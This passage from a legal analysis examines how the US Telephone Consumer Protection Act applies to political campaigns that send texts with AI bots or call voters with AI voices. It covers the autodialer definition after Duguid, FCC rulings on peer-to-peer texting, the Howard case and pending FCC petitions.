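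The Third Circuit had already interpreted the definition narrowly in *Dominguez v. Yahoo* (2018), after Yahoo sent one person about 27,800 unwanted texts meant for the number's previous holder. No appeals court seems to have accepted the footnote 7 argument, but the Supreme Court hasn't addressed it again, and the rulings against it don't bind courts in the rest of the country.

### The 100,000 texts

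The campaign in the earlier example took its 100,000 telephone numbers from a voter file, so its software didn't generate any of them. Under the prevailing reading of *Duguid*, the autodialer rule therefore doesn't require consent for the opening texts. The Institute for Free Speech makes the same point about campaigns that use "predefined contact lists". This slightly weakens its argument that the FCC's reading of "call" stifles political speech, since these campaigns are allowed to send their texts even if a text is a call. The Institute answers that the threat of lawsuits, including ones the campaigns would win, still deters them.

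The result depends on where the telephone numbers come from, as these cases show:

| How the text goes out | Did the software generate the telephone number? | Consent needed under the autodialer rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A person sends it to a number in the voter file | No | No |
| Software sends it to every number in the file | No | No, under *Duguid* |
| Software shuffles the file and then sends it | No | No, under *Beal*, *Borden* and *Soliman* |
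| A bot answers a voter who has texted the campaign | No, the voter's text supplied it | No |
| Software makes up numbers in an area code and texts them | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the campaign wants to test two versions of its opening text. Its software draws row 48,213 of the file at random, looks up the telephone number there and sends version A. The random number generator produced only the row number, and the telephone number was already in the file. Random assignment is the usual way to run such a test, so a broad reading of footnote 7 would have made ordinary campaign experiments risky.

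The roughly 11,000 texts that the bot writes don't fit the definition any better. Each is probably a separate call under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, since each is an attempt to communicate by telephone. But the bot replies to people who have just texted the campaign, so it doesn't need a number generator. This is true even though software writes the texts, because the login alerts in Duguid were also automatic and the Court's reasoning didn't depend on who composed them.

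The statute requires equipment that uses a generator to store or produce "telephone numbers to be called". One could still argue that a language model is itself a "random number generator", because a model usually picks each word at random from likely candidates, and the software needs random numbers to do this. But the software uses those numbers to choose the words of the text, not to store or produce telephone numbers.

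A more careful version of the argument relies on the word "capacity", because the definition covers equipment that can use a number generator, and a language model can write ten digits if asked. Yet almost any computer can generate random numbers, so this reading would bring back the problem with mobile phones that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid. In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), the Third Circuit looked at what the equipment did in the calls at issue. It ruled for a student loan company that had called people from its own records, without deciding whether the equipment could have done something else.

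The argument would be stronger if a campaign let an AI system find its own contacts. If a campaign gives an AI agent control of its texting account and tells it to reach more voters in a precinct, and the agent runs out of names and starts guessing telephone numbers, it is producing numbers to be called. The campaign could argue that a language model's guesses are neither random nor sequential, but an agent that adds one to the last number would closely resemble the machines Congress had in mind. No court appears to have ruled on either situation by early December 2026. Campaigns can avoid the issue by restricting the software to numbers in the voter file and numbers of people who have texted them.

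### Why the FCC's guide misleads voters

The FCC guide correctly says that autodialed political texts need consent, but sending texts automatically to a list is not autodialing in the legal sense. A campaign can therefore generally text 100,000 strangers from a voter file without breaking the autodialer rule.

A voter would be unlikely to learn this from the guide. It describes robotexts as "text messages generated through autodialing" but never defines an autodialer, which most people would take to mean a machine that dials automatically. The only other texts it mentions are those "sent manually". Texts that software sends automatically to an existing list are neither manual nor autodialed, and the guide omits them. The FCC last reviewed the guide almost four years after *Duguid*, so the omission can't be explained by the guide predating the decision.

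Someone who gets an obviously mass-produced text from an unfamiliar candidate may therefore conclude, usually wrongly, that the campaign broke federal law by texting without consent. The guide can mislead campaigns too, because it implies that a text needs consent unless a person sends it by hand. Under *Duguid*, a person's involvement doesn't matter if the numbers come from a list, although human involvement was central to a separate 2020 FCC ruling on P2P texting.

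## Whether a person pressing "send" takes a text outside the consent rule

Before *Duguid*, campaigns that texted strangers relied on the defense that a person had pressed a button to send each message. An FCC bureau accepted a version of this defense in 2020, on conditions that a texting bot would have trouble meeting. In May 2026, Joe Shields asked the FCC to reject it for high-volume systems in which the person only clicks. The click now matters less, though, because a campaign that texts people from a voter file generally isn't using an autodialer even if nobody clicks.

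### Why vendors built texting around a click

In P2P texting, a campaign uploads a list of voters to a vendor's platform. The platform puts each voter's name and number into a prewritten message, and a volunteer or paid worker presses "send". If the voter answers, the sender can write back. The *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2019) from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) quotes a *Slate* article that described volunteers "mashing on the send button" to reach up to 1,000 voters a day. Vendors advertised much higher speeds. One promised 3,000 texts an hour per worker, or one every 1.2 seconds. At that rate, one person could send the 100,000 opening texts in the earlier example in about 33 hours.

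Software could send campaign texts without anyone clicking, so the click was mainly there for legal reasons. The FCC had written in 2003 that the basic function of an autodialer is to dial numbers "without human intervention", and in 2016 that only "manually placed" texts were allowed without consent. Then, in 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that equipment could be an autodialer if it automatically dialed a stored list. A campaign could no longer count on arguing that its numbers came from a voter file, so it needed a person to press "send". Kory Langhofer, an elections lawyer in Arizona, told a television station that the texting apps "were created to get around the laws prohibiting automatic text messages". Common Dreams (2022) published a similar accusation from a critic of the industry.

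Clicking once for every text also mattered. In the system the Seventh Circuit considered in *Blow v. Bijora* (2017), people wrote the texts, chose when to send them and pressed a button. Those steps didn't necessarily take the system outside the autodialer definition, because the technology then sent the texts to hundreds or thousands of phones. But in *Frisch v. AllianceOne* (also 2017), a Wisconsin trial court found that calls were not autodialed when a worker started each one manually, such as by clicking a number on a screen. P2P platforms are much closer to the system in *Frisch*.

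### The 2018 petition and the 2020 ruling

On 3 May 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies and groups that provide or use this kind of texting, asked the FCC to confirm that the TCPA's limits on calls to mobile phones don't apply to it. Fox, in *TCPA Regulatory Update*, summarized the alliance's three arguments:

- P2P platforms are not autodialers.
- People who receive nonpolitical P2P texts already have a relationship with the sender and have consented.
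- People dial political P2P texts by hand, and those texts are not telephone solicitations.

A commentary on JD Supra pointed out that the argument about consent was odd, because anyone who has consent hardly needs the ruling. The argument about solicitations didn't help much either, since the consent rule covers robotexts on any subject.

The NAACP and Vote.org supported the petition. NCLC and other consumer groups opposed it, as did an individual, Matt Tucker, who calculated that one employee pressing a key could send 30,000 messages an hour.

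The chief of the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau granted the petition in part on 25 June 2020, without a vote by the commissioners. In the FCC's *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), the bureau ruled that equipment is an autodialer only if it can dial random or sequential numbers without human intervention. Sending a great many texts does not make it one. A texting platform is outside the definition if it meets two conditions:

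- It requires a person to "actively and affirmatively manually dial each recipient's number" and send the messages one at a time.
- It lacks the capacity to send more than one message without a person dialing each number.

The bureau did not decide whether any platform meets these conditions, because it knew too little about how the platforms work. It also left open how the FCC would interpret the autodialer definition as a whole, which the agency was reconsidering after a federal appeals court struck down parts of its earlier interpretation. The conditions don't require the sender to have any control over the message, although the alliance had said its users could edit a script or write their own text.

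The most important gap is the meaning of "manually dial", since nobody types in phone numbers on a typical P2P platform. Raney argued in *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis*, written for the political consultants' association AAPC, that a single click is enough because the FCC had decided in 1992 that speed dialing isn't autodialing. The headline of National Law Review's *HUGE TCPA NEWS* describes the ruling as covering platforms "requiring manual number entry", which would leave out most of the industry. Raney's reading fits better with the bureau's decision to grant the petition. But the 1992 decision is weak support for that reading, because the FCC excluded speed dialing on the grounds that the numbers aren't random or sequential, not because someone presses a button.

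### The consumer groups' challenge

NCLC and five other groups asked the full commission to reverse the ruling on 24 July 2020. Their argument, in NCLC's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020), went roughly like this:

1. The consent rule covers "any call" made with an autodialer, so what matters is what the equipment can do and not how someone sent a particular text.
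2. Equipment that automatically texts the numbers on a stored list is an autodialer.
3. Clicking "send" is not dialing, so on a P2P platform the system does the dialing.
4. The speed and volume of P2P texting show that the person contributes almost nothing.
5. P2P systems can also send texts without a click, as they do when they confirm a STOP request.
6. The FCC should interpret the TCPA in a way that prevents evasion.

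If all of this is right, P2P texts need consent.

The claim that clicking isn't dialing came from *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, which the Second Circuit decided about two months before the bureau's ruling, though the bureau didn't mention it. The court held that clicking "send" in a mass-texting program "is not the same thing as dialing a number", because the person only instructs the system to dial. If clicking counted as dialing, hardly any system would be automatic, since somebody always has to switch it on. This is persuasive where one click sends thousands of texts, but less obviously right where each text needs its own click, because people also text friends from their contact lists that way.

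The bureau had been inconsistent about volume. It wrote in one paragraph that sending many texts is "not probative" of whether a platform is an autodialer, and in another that it is "not determinative". NCLC found "not determinative" easier to accept, but asked whether the FCC would ignore a million calls a day when judging a claim that people had dialed them. The question seems fair, since one vendor advertised 200 texts a minute, or one every 0.3 seconds.

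The bureau had a better answer on evasion, reasoning that a sender who doesn't use an autodialer isn't evading a law about autodialers. NCLC replied that Congress had wanted the FCC to adapt the TCPA to new technology, and quoted Senator Hollings saying so in 1991. But Congress regulated a particular kind of equipment, not unwanted texts in general, which limits how far the FCC can adapt the law.

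The challenge could not succeed without the claim about stored lists, and the Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Duguid* about eight months later.

The FCC left the challenge undecided for almost six years. In October 2025 it announced it would dismiss a group of old filings unless the parties objected. NCLC (2026) submitted comments in that proceeding in January, asking the agency not to weaken other TCPA rules, but the bureau recorded no objection to the dismissal. On 12 May 2026 the bureau dismissed the challenge and ten other filings "with prejudice", so NCLC can't file the same challenge again.

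The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) concluded that nobody had objected and that the requests were therefore "moot or outdated". The bureau attributed this to changes in technology, consumer preferences or regulations, but didn't specify which change applied to which filing. It didn't respond to NCLC's arguments. The industry lawyers at TCPAWorld considered the issue "largely overshadowed" by *Duguid*, which is probably the best explanation for the dismissals.

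The 2020 ruling therefore still stands, although trial courts no longer have to follow it after *McLaughlin*. Vendors may not need it. According to RumbleUp's *Industry Insights For P2P Texting* (2025), P2P senders have not relied on the ruling since *Duguid*. Greg Pfundstein, the company's president, wrote that human intervention is "no longer a relevant factor" in defining an autodialer. RumbleUp has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it also advertises P2P texting as "human-powered", so it gains little by conceding that the autodialer rule doesn't require a person to press "send".

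### The Shields petition

Shields raised the question again on 21 May 2026, nine days after the dismissal, by petitioning the FCC to declare that a P2P system is an autodialer if it "uses a perfunctory human being for the sole purpose of clicking" a send button to transmit thousands of texts an hour. The bureau sought comment on the petition on 4 September, in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Comments were due on 5 October and replies on 19 October, about two weeks before the midterms.

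The same notice covered a request by the advocacy group Club for Growth to let political callers use AI voices without consent, and that request got most of the public attention. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, urged NCLC's supporters to oppose it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had joined NCLC's challenge in 2020, says it also directed its reply comments at the Club for Growth. It is unclear how many commenters addressed Shields's question or what they told the FCC about it. The FCC appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026.

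The best argument for Shields is one NCLC made in 2020, that a worker who sends a text every second or so makes no decision about it and the click is there only for legal reasons. The main obstacle is again *Duguid*, in which the Supreme Court treated a number generator as a necessary feature of an autodialer. The petition, as the FCC quotes it, mentions the person and the number of texts but not a number generator, so the FCC could hardly grant it in that form. If the FCC did, trial courts would be free to disagree.

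A narrower version might be worth adopting, in which the FCC declares that a platform that generates its own phone numbers needs consent even if a worker perfunctorily clicks to send each text. If such a click counts as manual dialing, a platform that makes up numbers in sequence meets the 2020 conditions and needs no consent, although it would reach hospitals and emergency lines much as the machines of 1991 did. *Duguid* wouldn't prevent this declaration, because the Court did not decide whether clicking is dialing.

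### What the click means for a texting bot

In the earlier example, people click to send 100,000 opening texts, and the bot then writes and sends roughly 11,000 replies without human involvement. Nobody manually dials those replies, so they don't meet the bureau's conditions. A campaign might argue that the first click covers the whole conversation, since the P2P Alliance described its texts as the start of a "two-way communication", but that argument is weak because the conditions apply to every message and each reply is probably a new call under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Howard*.

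The bot could even remove the opening texts' protection, because the bureau also required that the platform be unable to send multiple messages without a person. NCLC's evidence on this point was weak in 2020 because it relied on automatic confirmations of STOP requests, a minor function that the FCC had already allowed. A texting bot's main purpose, however, is to send messages automatically. A campaign could put the bot on a separate platform, but NCLC maintained that the FCC treats connected equipment as one system. The FCC took that view in a 2015 order, but an appeals court later set aside the order's autodialer sections, so it may no longer hold.

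A bot that fails the 2020 conditions is not necessarily an autodialer. The bureau ruled that a platform is not an autodialer if it needs a person for every text, but that doesn't mean every platform that works without a person is one. Facebook's system, for example, sent login alerts automatically and was not an autodialer.

The consent rule covers every call made with an autodialer, so in principle it could cover even a single text replying to a voter who wrote first, though that voter may have consented by writing. But a bot that only answers incoming texts doesn't need a number generator, so its equipment is unlikely to qualify as an autodialer.

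Campaigns can divide the work between people and software in other ways. A cautious campaign might have the AI draft each text and a person approve it. At the other extreme, the AI also sends the opening texts, as Campaigns & Elections described Convos's product. If the numbers come from a voter file, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Who sends the texts | Meets the 2020 conditions? | Autodialer if the FCC agrees with Shields? | Autodialer under *Duguid*? |
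|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts each text, and a person approves and sends it | Probably, if a click counts as dialing | Yes, if the person only clicks | No |
| A person sends the opening text, and the bot sends the replies | Not for the replies, and perhaps not for the opening texts | Yes for the opening texts, if the person only clicks; unclear for the replies | No |
| AI sends the opening text and the replies | No | Probably | No |

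Shields's approach depends heavily on how carefully the person reads. Approving 11,000 drafts at 15 seconds each takes about 46 hours. At 1.2 seconds each, it takes less than four hours, but nobody could check the drafts properly. Either way, the person clicks once per text and the voter can't tell the difference, so proving in a lawsuit which kind of approval took place would probably require the vendor's records. The 2020 conditions are easier to apply, but they treat careless and careful clicks the same.

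The petition also leaves a gap, because it covers systems with a token person but doesn't mention systems with no person at all. If the FCC adopted its wording literally, a campaign could try to escape the ruling by removing the people who click "send". The agency would presumably have to cover fully automatic systems too, which would conflict with *Duguid* even more directly.

Even under *Duguid*, pressing "send" could matter if an AI agent generated new phone numbers and a person approved each text. The campaign could cite the 2020 ruling and argue that a person had dialed every number. A voter who sued could cite *Duran* and reply that the person had only told the software to dial.

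## AI voices, and the request to let political callers use them without consent

The TCPA requires consent for a call to a mobile phone if the call uses either an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". A volunteer who dials a voter's mobile number by hand and plays a recording therefore breaks the rule unless the voter agreed beforehand. The FCC reminded campaigns of this in 2012 and pointed out that political calls don't qualify for the act's emergency exception, according to Inside Political Law's *FCC Issues Enforcement Advisory on Political Telephone Calls* (2012).

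Campaigns therefore face much tighter limits on AI voices than on AI-written text. Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to loosen the limits on AI voices in political calls.

### The fake Biden call and the 2024 ruling

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters answered calls in which an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Joe Biden suggested they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, although people can vote in both. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2024) identified the sender as Steve Kramer and noted that the calls were spoofed, meaning they showed false caller information. Kramer, a political consultant, claimed he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, as Swenson reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). A jury acquitted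 Kramer of voter suppression, but the FCC fined him $6 million, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC announced a declaratory ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. The commissioners adopted it unanimously, according to Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*. The ruling treats an AI voice like a recording, so a campaign can use one to call anybody who has given prior express consent. Calling the ruling a ban is therefore too strong, though many people still do, and Swenson (2024) reported in *It seems like something from the far-off future* that the agency had "outlawed" robocalls with AI voices.

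Trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading, but they would probably reach the same result, because it is hard to see what an artificial voice could be if a computer-generated one doesn't count. Six months before the FCC's ruling, the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice in *Trim v. Reward Zone* as a humanlike sound produced by AI. That description is weak support by itself, because the court had written a few pages earlier that it didn't need to define "artificial", and it cited a 2021 magazine article to explain a word that Congress chose in 1991. But speech synthesizers already existed in 1991, so the word's meaning at that time easily covers AI voices too.

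A campaign might argue that the rule was meant for machines that can't respond to the person called, and that a modern voice bot can answer questions. The plaintiff in *Trim* made a similar argument about the law's purpose, claiming that Congress had objected to "agentless" calls in which nobody could respond to the person who picked up. The court refused to consider the argument because it found the statute's wording clear. A campaign would face the same problem, because a voice that can hold a conversation is still artificial.

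### Why a written AI message has no voice

In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit case, Lucine Trim sued over at least three marketing texts from a company she had never been a customer of. The texts contained only words and a link, but Trim argued that they used a prerecorded voice because the company had written them in advance and one dictionary definition of "voice" is an instrument or medium of expression.

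The court held that a voice must be audible. In dictionaries from around 1991, the main meaning of "voice" was the sound people make when they speak. The figurative meaning, as in a party becoming "the voice of the workers", came later in the entries. The court also relied on the TCPA's caller identification provision, reasoning that Congress would not have needed to mention texts separately there if every text had a voice.

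IONCandidate's makers advertise that the bot answers in the candidate's own voice, meaning that it imitates how the candidate expresses things. The court rejected this figurative sense of "voice", so the bot doesn't use an artificial voice as long as it only writes, however closely it imitates the candidate.

The roughly 11,000 replies in the earlier example therefore fall outside the 2024 ruling, even though AI writes every one of them. If Kramer had texted the fake Biden message's false advice to a list of voters, the artificial-voice rule would not have applied either, although other laws against deceiving voters might have. The rule protects people from having to listen to machines, so it limits deception only when the deception is spoken.

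### A text with a video in it

The distinction between texts and voice calls is less clear when a text includes sound. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Trim* that a multimedia message, which can carry video and audio files, could include an artificial or prerecorded voice.

The January 2026 case *Howard v. Republican National Committee* concerned a video of Ivanka Trump that downloaded automatically to Jacob Howard's phone and appeared as a still image with a play button. The court accepted that the video contained a prerecorded voice but ruled for the committee by two votes to one.

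The Ninth Circuit majority's argument depends on the verb in the statute, which makes it unlawful "to make any call" using such a voice. The majority reasoned that making a call means beginning it. The committee began this call with written words and a silent picture, and Howard would hear the recording only after deciding to tap it. The judges compared this to a live caller who asks whether someone would like to hear a recorded message. They also worried that a rule covering any recording played during a call would make it illegal for a business to phone a customer, put the customer on hold, and play music with singing in it.

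Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. In Rawlinson's view, the video was part of the call because it arrived with the text, and the majority had effectively replaced "make" with "begin". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and NCLC had similarly argued, in a brief supporting Howard, that the rule applies whether a recording plays automatically or the recipient has to start it, according to EPIC's *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

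Voicemail is the hardest case for the majority. TCPAWorld's *Ninth Circuit appears to confirm SMS messages are calls under the TCPA* (2026) describes the decision as clashing with rulings that prerecorded voicemails need consent. People also have to press something to hear a voicemail. The majority answered that a recorded voicemail intrudes as soon as the person plays it, because the whole message is a recording. Howard got a written message that was complete without the video, along with a picture showing what the video was. This difference is real, but it is more about how much the recipient knows before pressing play than about how the call began.

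In *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call*, law professor Goldman (2026) attributes the whole dispute to the statute's age. Goldman argues that laws written for one medium eventually fail as media merge, and that applying a 1991 law on phone calls to video files makes no sense. Under the dissent's reading, nobody could text a video to a mobile phone without prior consent. The majority's reading at least avoids this result, which the majority thought might raise serious free-speech problems.

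The decision gives campaigns some leeway, mostly in the western states. *You Had Me at Hello* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes it as apparently the first federal appeals ruling to draw the line so clearly at the start of a call. Courts elsewhere are free to agree with Rawlinson.

### Voice notes, callbacks and handovers

A campaign can combine writing and speech in several other ways. No court appears to have ruled on an AI campaign bot that does any of these things, but *Trim* and *Howard* suggest the following answers:

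| What the campaign does | Does the artificial-voice rule require consent? |
|---|---|
| Its bot writes a text | No |
| It texts a video that the voter must tap to play | No, under *Howard* |
| Its bot adds a spoken clip to a written reply | Probably not, under *Howard* |
| Its bot sends a voice note with no written words | Unclear |
| It leaves a voicemail in an AI voice | Yes |
| It texts a phone number, and an AI voice answers voters who call | Probably not |
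| An AI voice phones the voter | Yes |
| A person phones and asks whether the voter will talk to an AI voice | Probably not, under *Howard* |

The voice note without written words is close to a voicemail because the whole message is a recording. The voter sees an audio file from an unfamiliar number and has to play it to learn what it is. A campaign could reduce the risk by adding a line of text that names the sender and describes the clip, since the majority in *Howard* relied on the written message and the informative picture.

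Autoplay could also change the answer. The majority considered phones set to play videos on arrival, and concluded that people who choose this setting have consented to hearing the recordings. It also noted that nobody had claimed the setting was common enough for a sender to expect it. If phone makers turned autoplay on for everyone, the consent argument would be much weaker, and a campaign that texted a talking video would come closer to beginning a call with a recorded voice. Phones and cars that read texts aloud are different because the recipient's device produces the voice and the campaign sends only words.

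The rule applies to someone who makes a call using an artificial voice. When a voter taps a phone number in a campaign's text, the voter makes the call, so the rule doesn't require the campaign to get consent. If the voter instead writes "call me" and an AI voice phones back, the campaign makes the call and needs consent. The voter's message may well provide that consent, at least for that call, though perhaps not if the voter expected a person.

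The last row of the table could matter most in practice. In *Howard*, the majority gave the example of a live caller who, after the call has begun, asks whether the other person will take an automated survey, and it saw no violation. A campaign could follow the example by having a volunteer say hello and offer to connect the voter to an AI assistant, which might then talk for 20 minutes. As with clicking "send" in P2P texting, a few seconds of human work would change how the law treats a much longer exchange with a machine. But unlike the recipient of a P2P text, the voter would hear a person first and have a chance to refuse. If the volunteer transferred the call without asking, the result would be less certain. The example of hold music suggests that no consent is needed, while the majority's emphasis on Howard's choice to press play suggests the opposite.

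### What Club for Growth asked for

These workarounds would be largely unnecessary if the FCC granted the petition that Club for Growth filed on 31 August 2026. The group wants political callers to be allowed to call mobile phones using artificial or prerecorded voices, explicitly including AI-generated voices, without prior express consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that Michael P. Donnelly, the group's chief operating officer and general counsel, signed the petition.

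The relief would cover anyone making noncommercial political calls, not just Club for Growth. That includes candidates, parties, political action committees and advocacy groups of any political leaning, as well as the companies that make calls for them. A call selling $30 campaign hats would presumably still need consent.

The group offered to accept four conditions:

- A caller could make no more than three calls to the same line in any 30 days.
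- Each call would include an automated way to opt out.
- The caller would have to keep its own do-not-call list.
- The person called could not be charged for the call.

Campaigns already know the first three, because the FCC applies them to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines, which it has exempted from the consent requirement since 1992. Club for Growth argues that extending this exemption to mobile phones would make the rules more uniform. It also cites a second precedent, a set of exemptions for automated calls to mobile phones about package deliveries.

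According to the petition, the group and its affiliated committees wanted to use AI calling tools before the midterms, including to reach voters in more languages. The group also expected polls to be more accurate if pollsters could reach more people. The petition's larger argument is that the current rules "chill important political speech". ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes the group's president, David McIntosh, who argued that the Constitution protects talking to a voter "at least as highly as a delivery update".

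For a campaign with 100,000 mobile numbers, the exemption would allow up to 300,000 AI-voice calls in 30 days. These could be recorded messages or, as Swenson noted, live conversations run by a language model. For live conversations, a campaign could use much the same technology as a texting bot but wouldn't have to wait for the voter to reply before starting the conversation.

### Whether the FCC can grant it

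Club for Growth called its filing a petition for a waiver, but a waiver alone would not be enough. The FCC can waive the consent requirement only in its own rules. Congress also put the requirement in the TCPA, so voters could still sue under the statute. When the FCC sought comment, it pointed out that the petition also requests an exemption from the act.

The TCPA gives the FCC separate powers to exempt calls to home lines and calls to mobile phones. For mobile phones, the FCC may exempt calls that are "not charged to the called party" if it sets any conditions needed to protect privacy. This power isn't limited to particular subjects and doesn't exclude political calls, so the statute's wording probably allows the FCC to grant some version of the request. A court would also have more reason to respect an exemption than an ordinary FCC interpretation, because Congress expressly gave the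 agency the power to make exemptions.

The requirement that calls be free could be hard to meet. Many people have unlimited calling, but a call arguably isn't free for someone with limited minutes, and a campaign working from a voter file can't tell what kind of plan each voter has. The group accepts the condition but doesn't explain how callers would comply.

The privacy requirement is the bigger obstacle, and the existing exemptions help the group less than McIntosh suggested. According to JD Supra's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*, the FCC lets banks send automated fraud alerts to mobile phones if the alerts are free to the recipient, but only to a number the customer has provided. A banking trade group asked the FCC to loosen even that condition. Bank customers usually want to know about fraud on their accounts, whereas a voter may never have given the campaign a number or heard of the candidate.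 The FCC has also refused to exempt some calls to existing customers, turning down a request that covered calls about people's mortgages, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*.

The comparison with landlines is stronger. When Congress passed the TCPA, mobile calls were expensive and the person who answered often paid for them. That reason for treating the two kinds of phone differently has mostly disappeared, and many people have no landline at all. Howard's residential line, for example, was a mobile phone. Credit unions had asked the FCC to drop the same distinction for informational calls, describing it as "antiquated", according to another edition of the tracker from JD Supra. But if mobiles have become people's home phones, the FCC could just as reasonably remove the distinction by limiting recorded calls to landlines more strictly.

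McIntosh's constitutional argument also has some force, since the FCC already favors some kinds of speech by exempting them. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones argued that Congress had discriminated against their speech by exempting calls to collect debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court agreed, but it struck down the debt-collection exemption and left the consent rule in place, so the consultants still needed consent to make the calls. A court that accepted McIntosh's comparison might likewise end the exemption for package deliveries rather than create one for campaigns. An exemption for political calls alone could also invite a challenge from charities or religious groups, whose speech it would leave out.

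### The objections, and the group's answers

NCLC's main objection is that three calls in 30 days is a weak limit. The limit applies to each caller separately, and Rouzer points to the many campaigns, committees and nonprofits that could use the exemption. If 20 of them each made three calls, a voter would get 60 calls in 30 days, and each opt-out would stop calls from only one of the 20.

Rouzer also objects that callers would have ten days to honor a request to stop. Someone who opted out on 24 October could still have received calls from the same group up to election day. The cap makes this less serious, because the group could make at most three calls in that period. The number of separate callers is a bigger problem, and the offered conditions don't address it.

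Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, objected to the petition and predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Her objection is partly about timing. In a statement on 8 October, she warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day", when there would be little time to correct a false message. She does not oppose all use of AI on phone networks, and wrote in a statement on the 2024 ruling that the technology could also help combat unwanted robocalls. Common Cause, a group that works on voting and elections, also opposed the request.

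Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the exemption would weaken a deterrent. The best answer to the fear that the FCC would be legalizing another fake Biden call is that laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of deception would still apply. But the New Hampshire case supports Harper, because the criminal charges failed and the federal penalties for the calls did not depend on them. In an earlier case, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman were fined about $5.1 million under the TCPA for recorded calls that falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas about voting by mail. A consent rule is easier to enforce than a rule against deception because nobody has to prove what the caller intended or that anyone believed the message.

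Live conversations raise further problems. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on voting and democracy, told Swenson that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. Harper added that voters might not know how an AI agent was recording or reusing what they told it. Rouzer worries that chatbots' tendency to agree with people could push some of them toward extremism. Texting bots raise the same problems, and campaigns can already use them without consent, so these objections partly support regulating AI conversations in any form. But a phone call gives voters less time to think or check a claim, and often leaves no written record.

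None of the conditions listed by the Dispute Index would require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated or ban them from imitating a real person. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reported that the FCC had proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices in 2024.

EPIC asked the FCC to reject the petition completely. It argued that an unwanted call to a mobile phone is at least as disruptive when it is political, and that there is no workable definition of the calls the group wants to exempt. Without one, callers could claim the exemption for a survey that mentions an election but collects leads for an insurer, or for fundraising by a committee that spends almost nothing on campaigning. The word "noncommercial" would exclude obvious sales calls, but someone would have to decide which of the rest qualify, probably after voters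 had received them.

Club for Growth responded that it wasn't trying to promote robocalls, and that the calls it had in mind weren't robocalls. That may be fair for a live conversation with an AI system, which has little in common with a recording played to thousands of people. But the TCPA's consent rule depends on whether the voice is artificial, not on whether the call is considered a robocall. The requested exemption would also cover ordinary prerecorded messages, which most people would call robocalls.

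### No ruling before the midterms

Four days after Club for Growth filed the request, the FCC's consumer bureau sought comment on it together with the Shields petition. Replies were due on 19 October, and Swenson reported that the FCC could rule as soon as late October.

There appears to have been no ruling on the petition by early December 2026. The Dispute Index still listed it as pending on 20 October, and EPIC's 30 October account of its opposition to the petition mentions no decision. Campaigns therefore needed consent for AI-voice calls to mobile phones through election day, and they still do. The petition could matter in later elections because the exemption it requests covers political calls in general.

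## What a voter consents to by replying, and how consent ends

A texting bot that works from a voter file generally doesn't need consent under *Duguid*. That could change if the FCC sided with Shields, and AI-voice calls to mobile phones already need consent. If a campaign had to prove that voters had agreed to hear from it, the obvious evidence would be their replies.

### The argument that a reply is consent

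The TCPA doesn't define "prior express consent", so the campaign would probably start from two FCC statements. The first is in the agency's 1992 order, its first under the act, where the FCC reasoned that people who knowingly release their phone numbers have in effect invited calls to them, unless they give instructions to the contrary. A court exhibit in *Pimental v. Google, Inc. et al*, available on Justia, reproduces that order.

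The second comes from a 2015 order in which the FCC responded to 21 petitions, according to the Federal Register (2015). One petitioner was the Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA), whose *Reply Comments on Petition for Declaratory Ruling* describe a customer who texts a store to ask for a specific offer or other information and gets one text back. The FCC ruled that an immediate, one-time reply of this kind is lawful. It considered the reply "fulfillment of the consumer's request" rather than telemarketing, as the National Law Review quoted the order.

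A campaign could combine the two statements into an argument like this:

1. A text that sells nothing needs only prior express consent, which a voter can give without signing anything.
2. People who knowingly give out their phone number have agreed to receive calls and texts there.
3. A voter who texts a campaign gives it the number.
4. A voter who asks the campaign a question has also requested an answer.
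5. Each further message from the voter is a further request.

If all of this is right, voters have consented to the bot's roughly 11,000 replies in the earlier example. After *McLaughlin*, trial courts don't have to follow either FCC statement, but they may well start with them because the TCPA itself offers so little guidance.

The argument doesn't apply to the opening texts, though. Consent has to be *prior*, and a voter replies only after getting the opening text. If those 100,000 texts needed consent, the campaign would have broken the rule by sending them, even if 7,000 voters later sent friendly replies.

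### Did the voter give out the number?

The third step is the weakest. The campaign already had the voter's number from a voter file or a data broker, so the voter released nothing new by replying, and the phone attached the number to the reply automatically.

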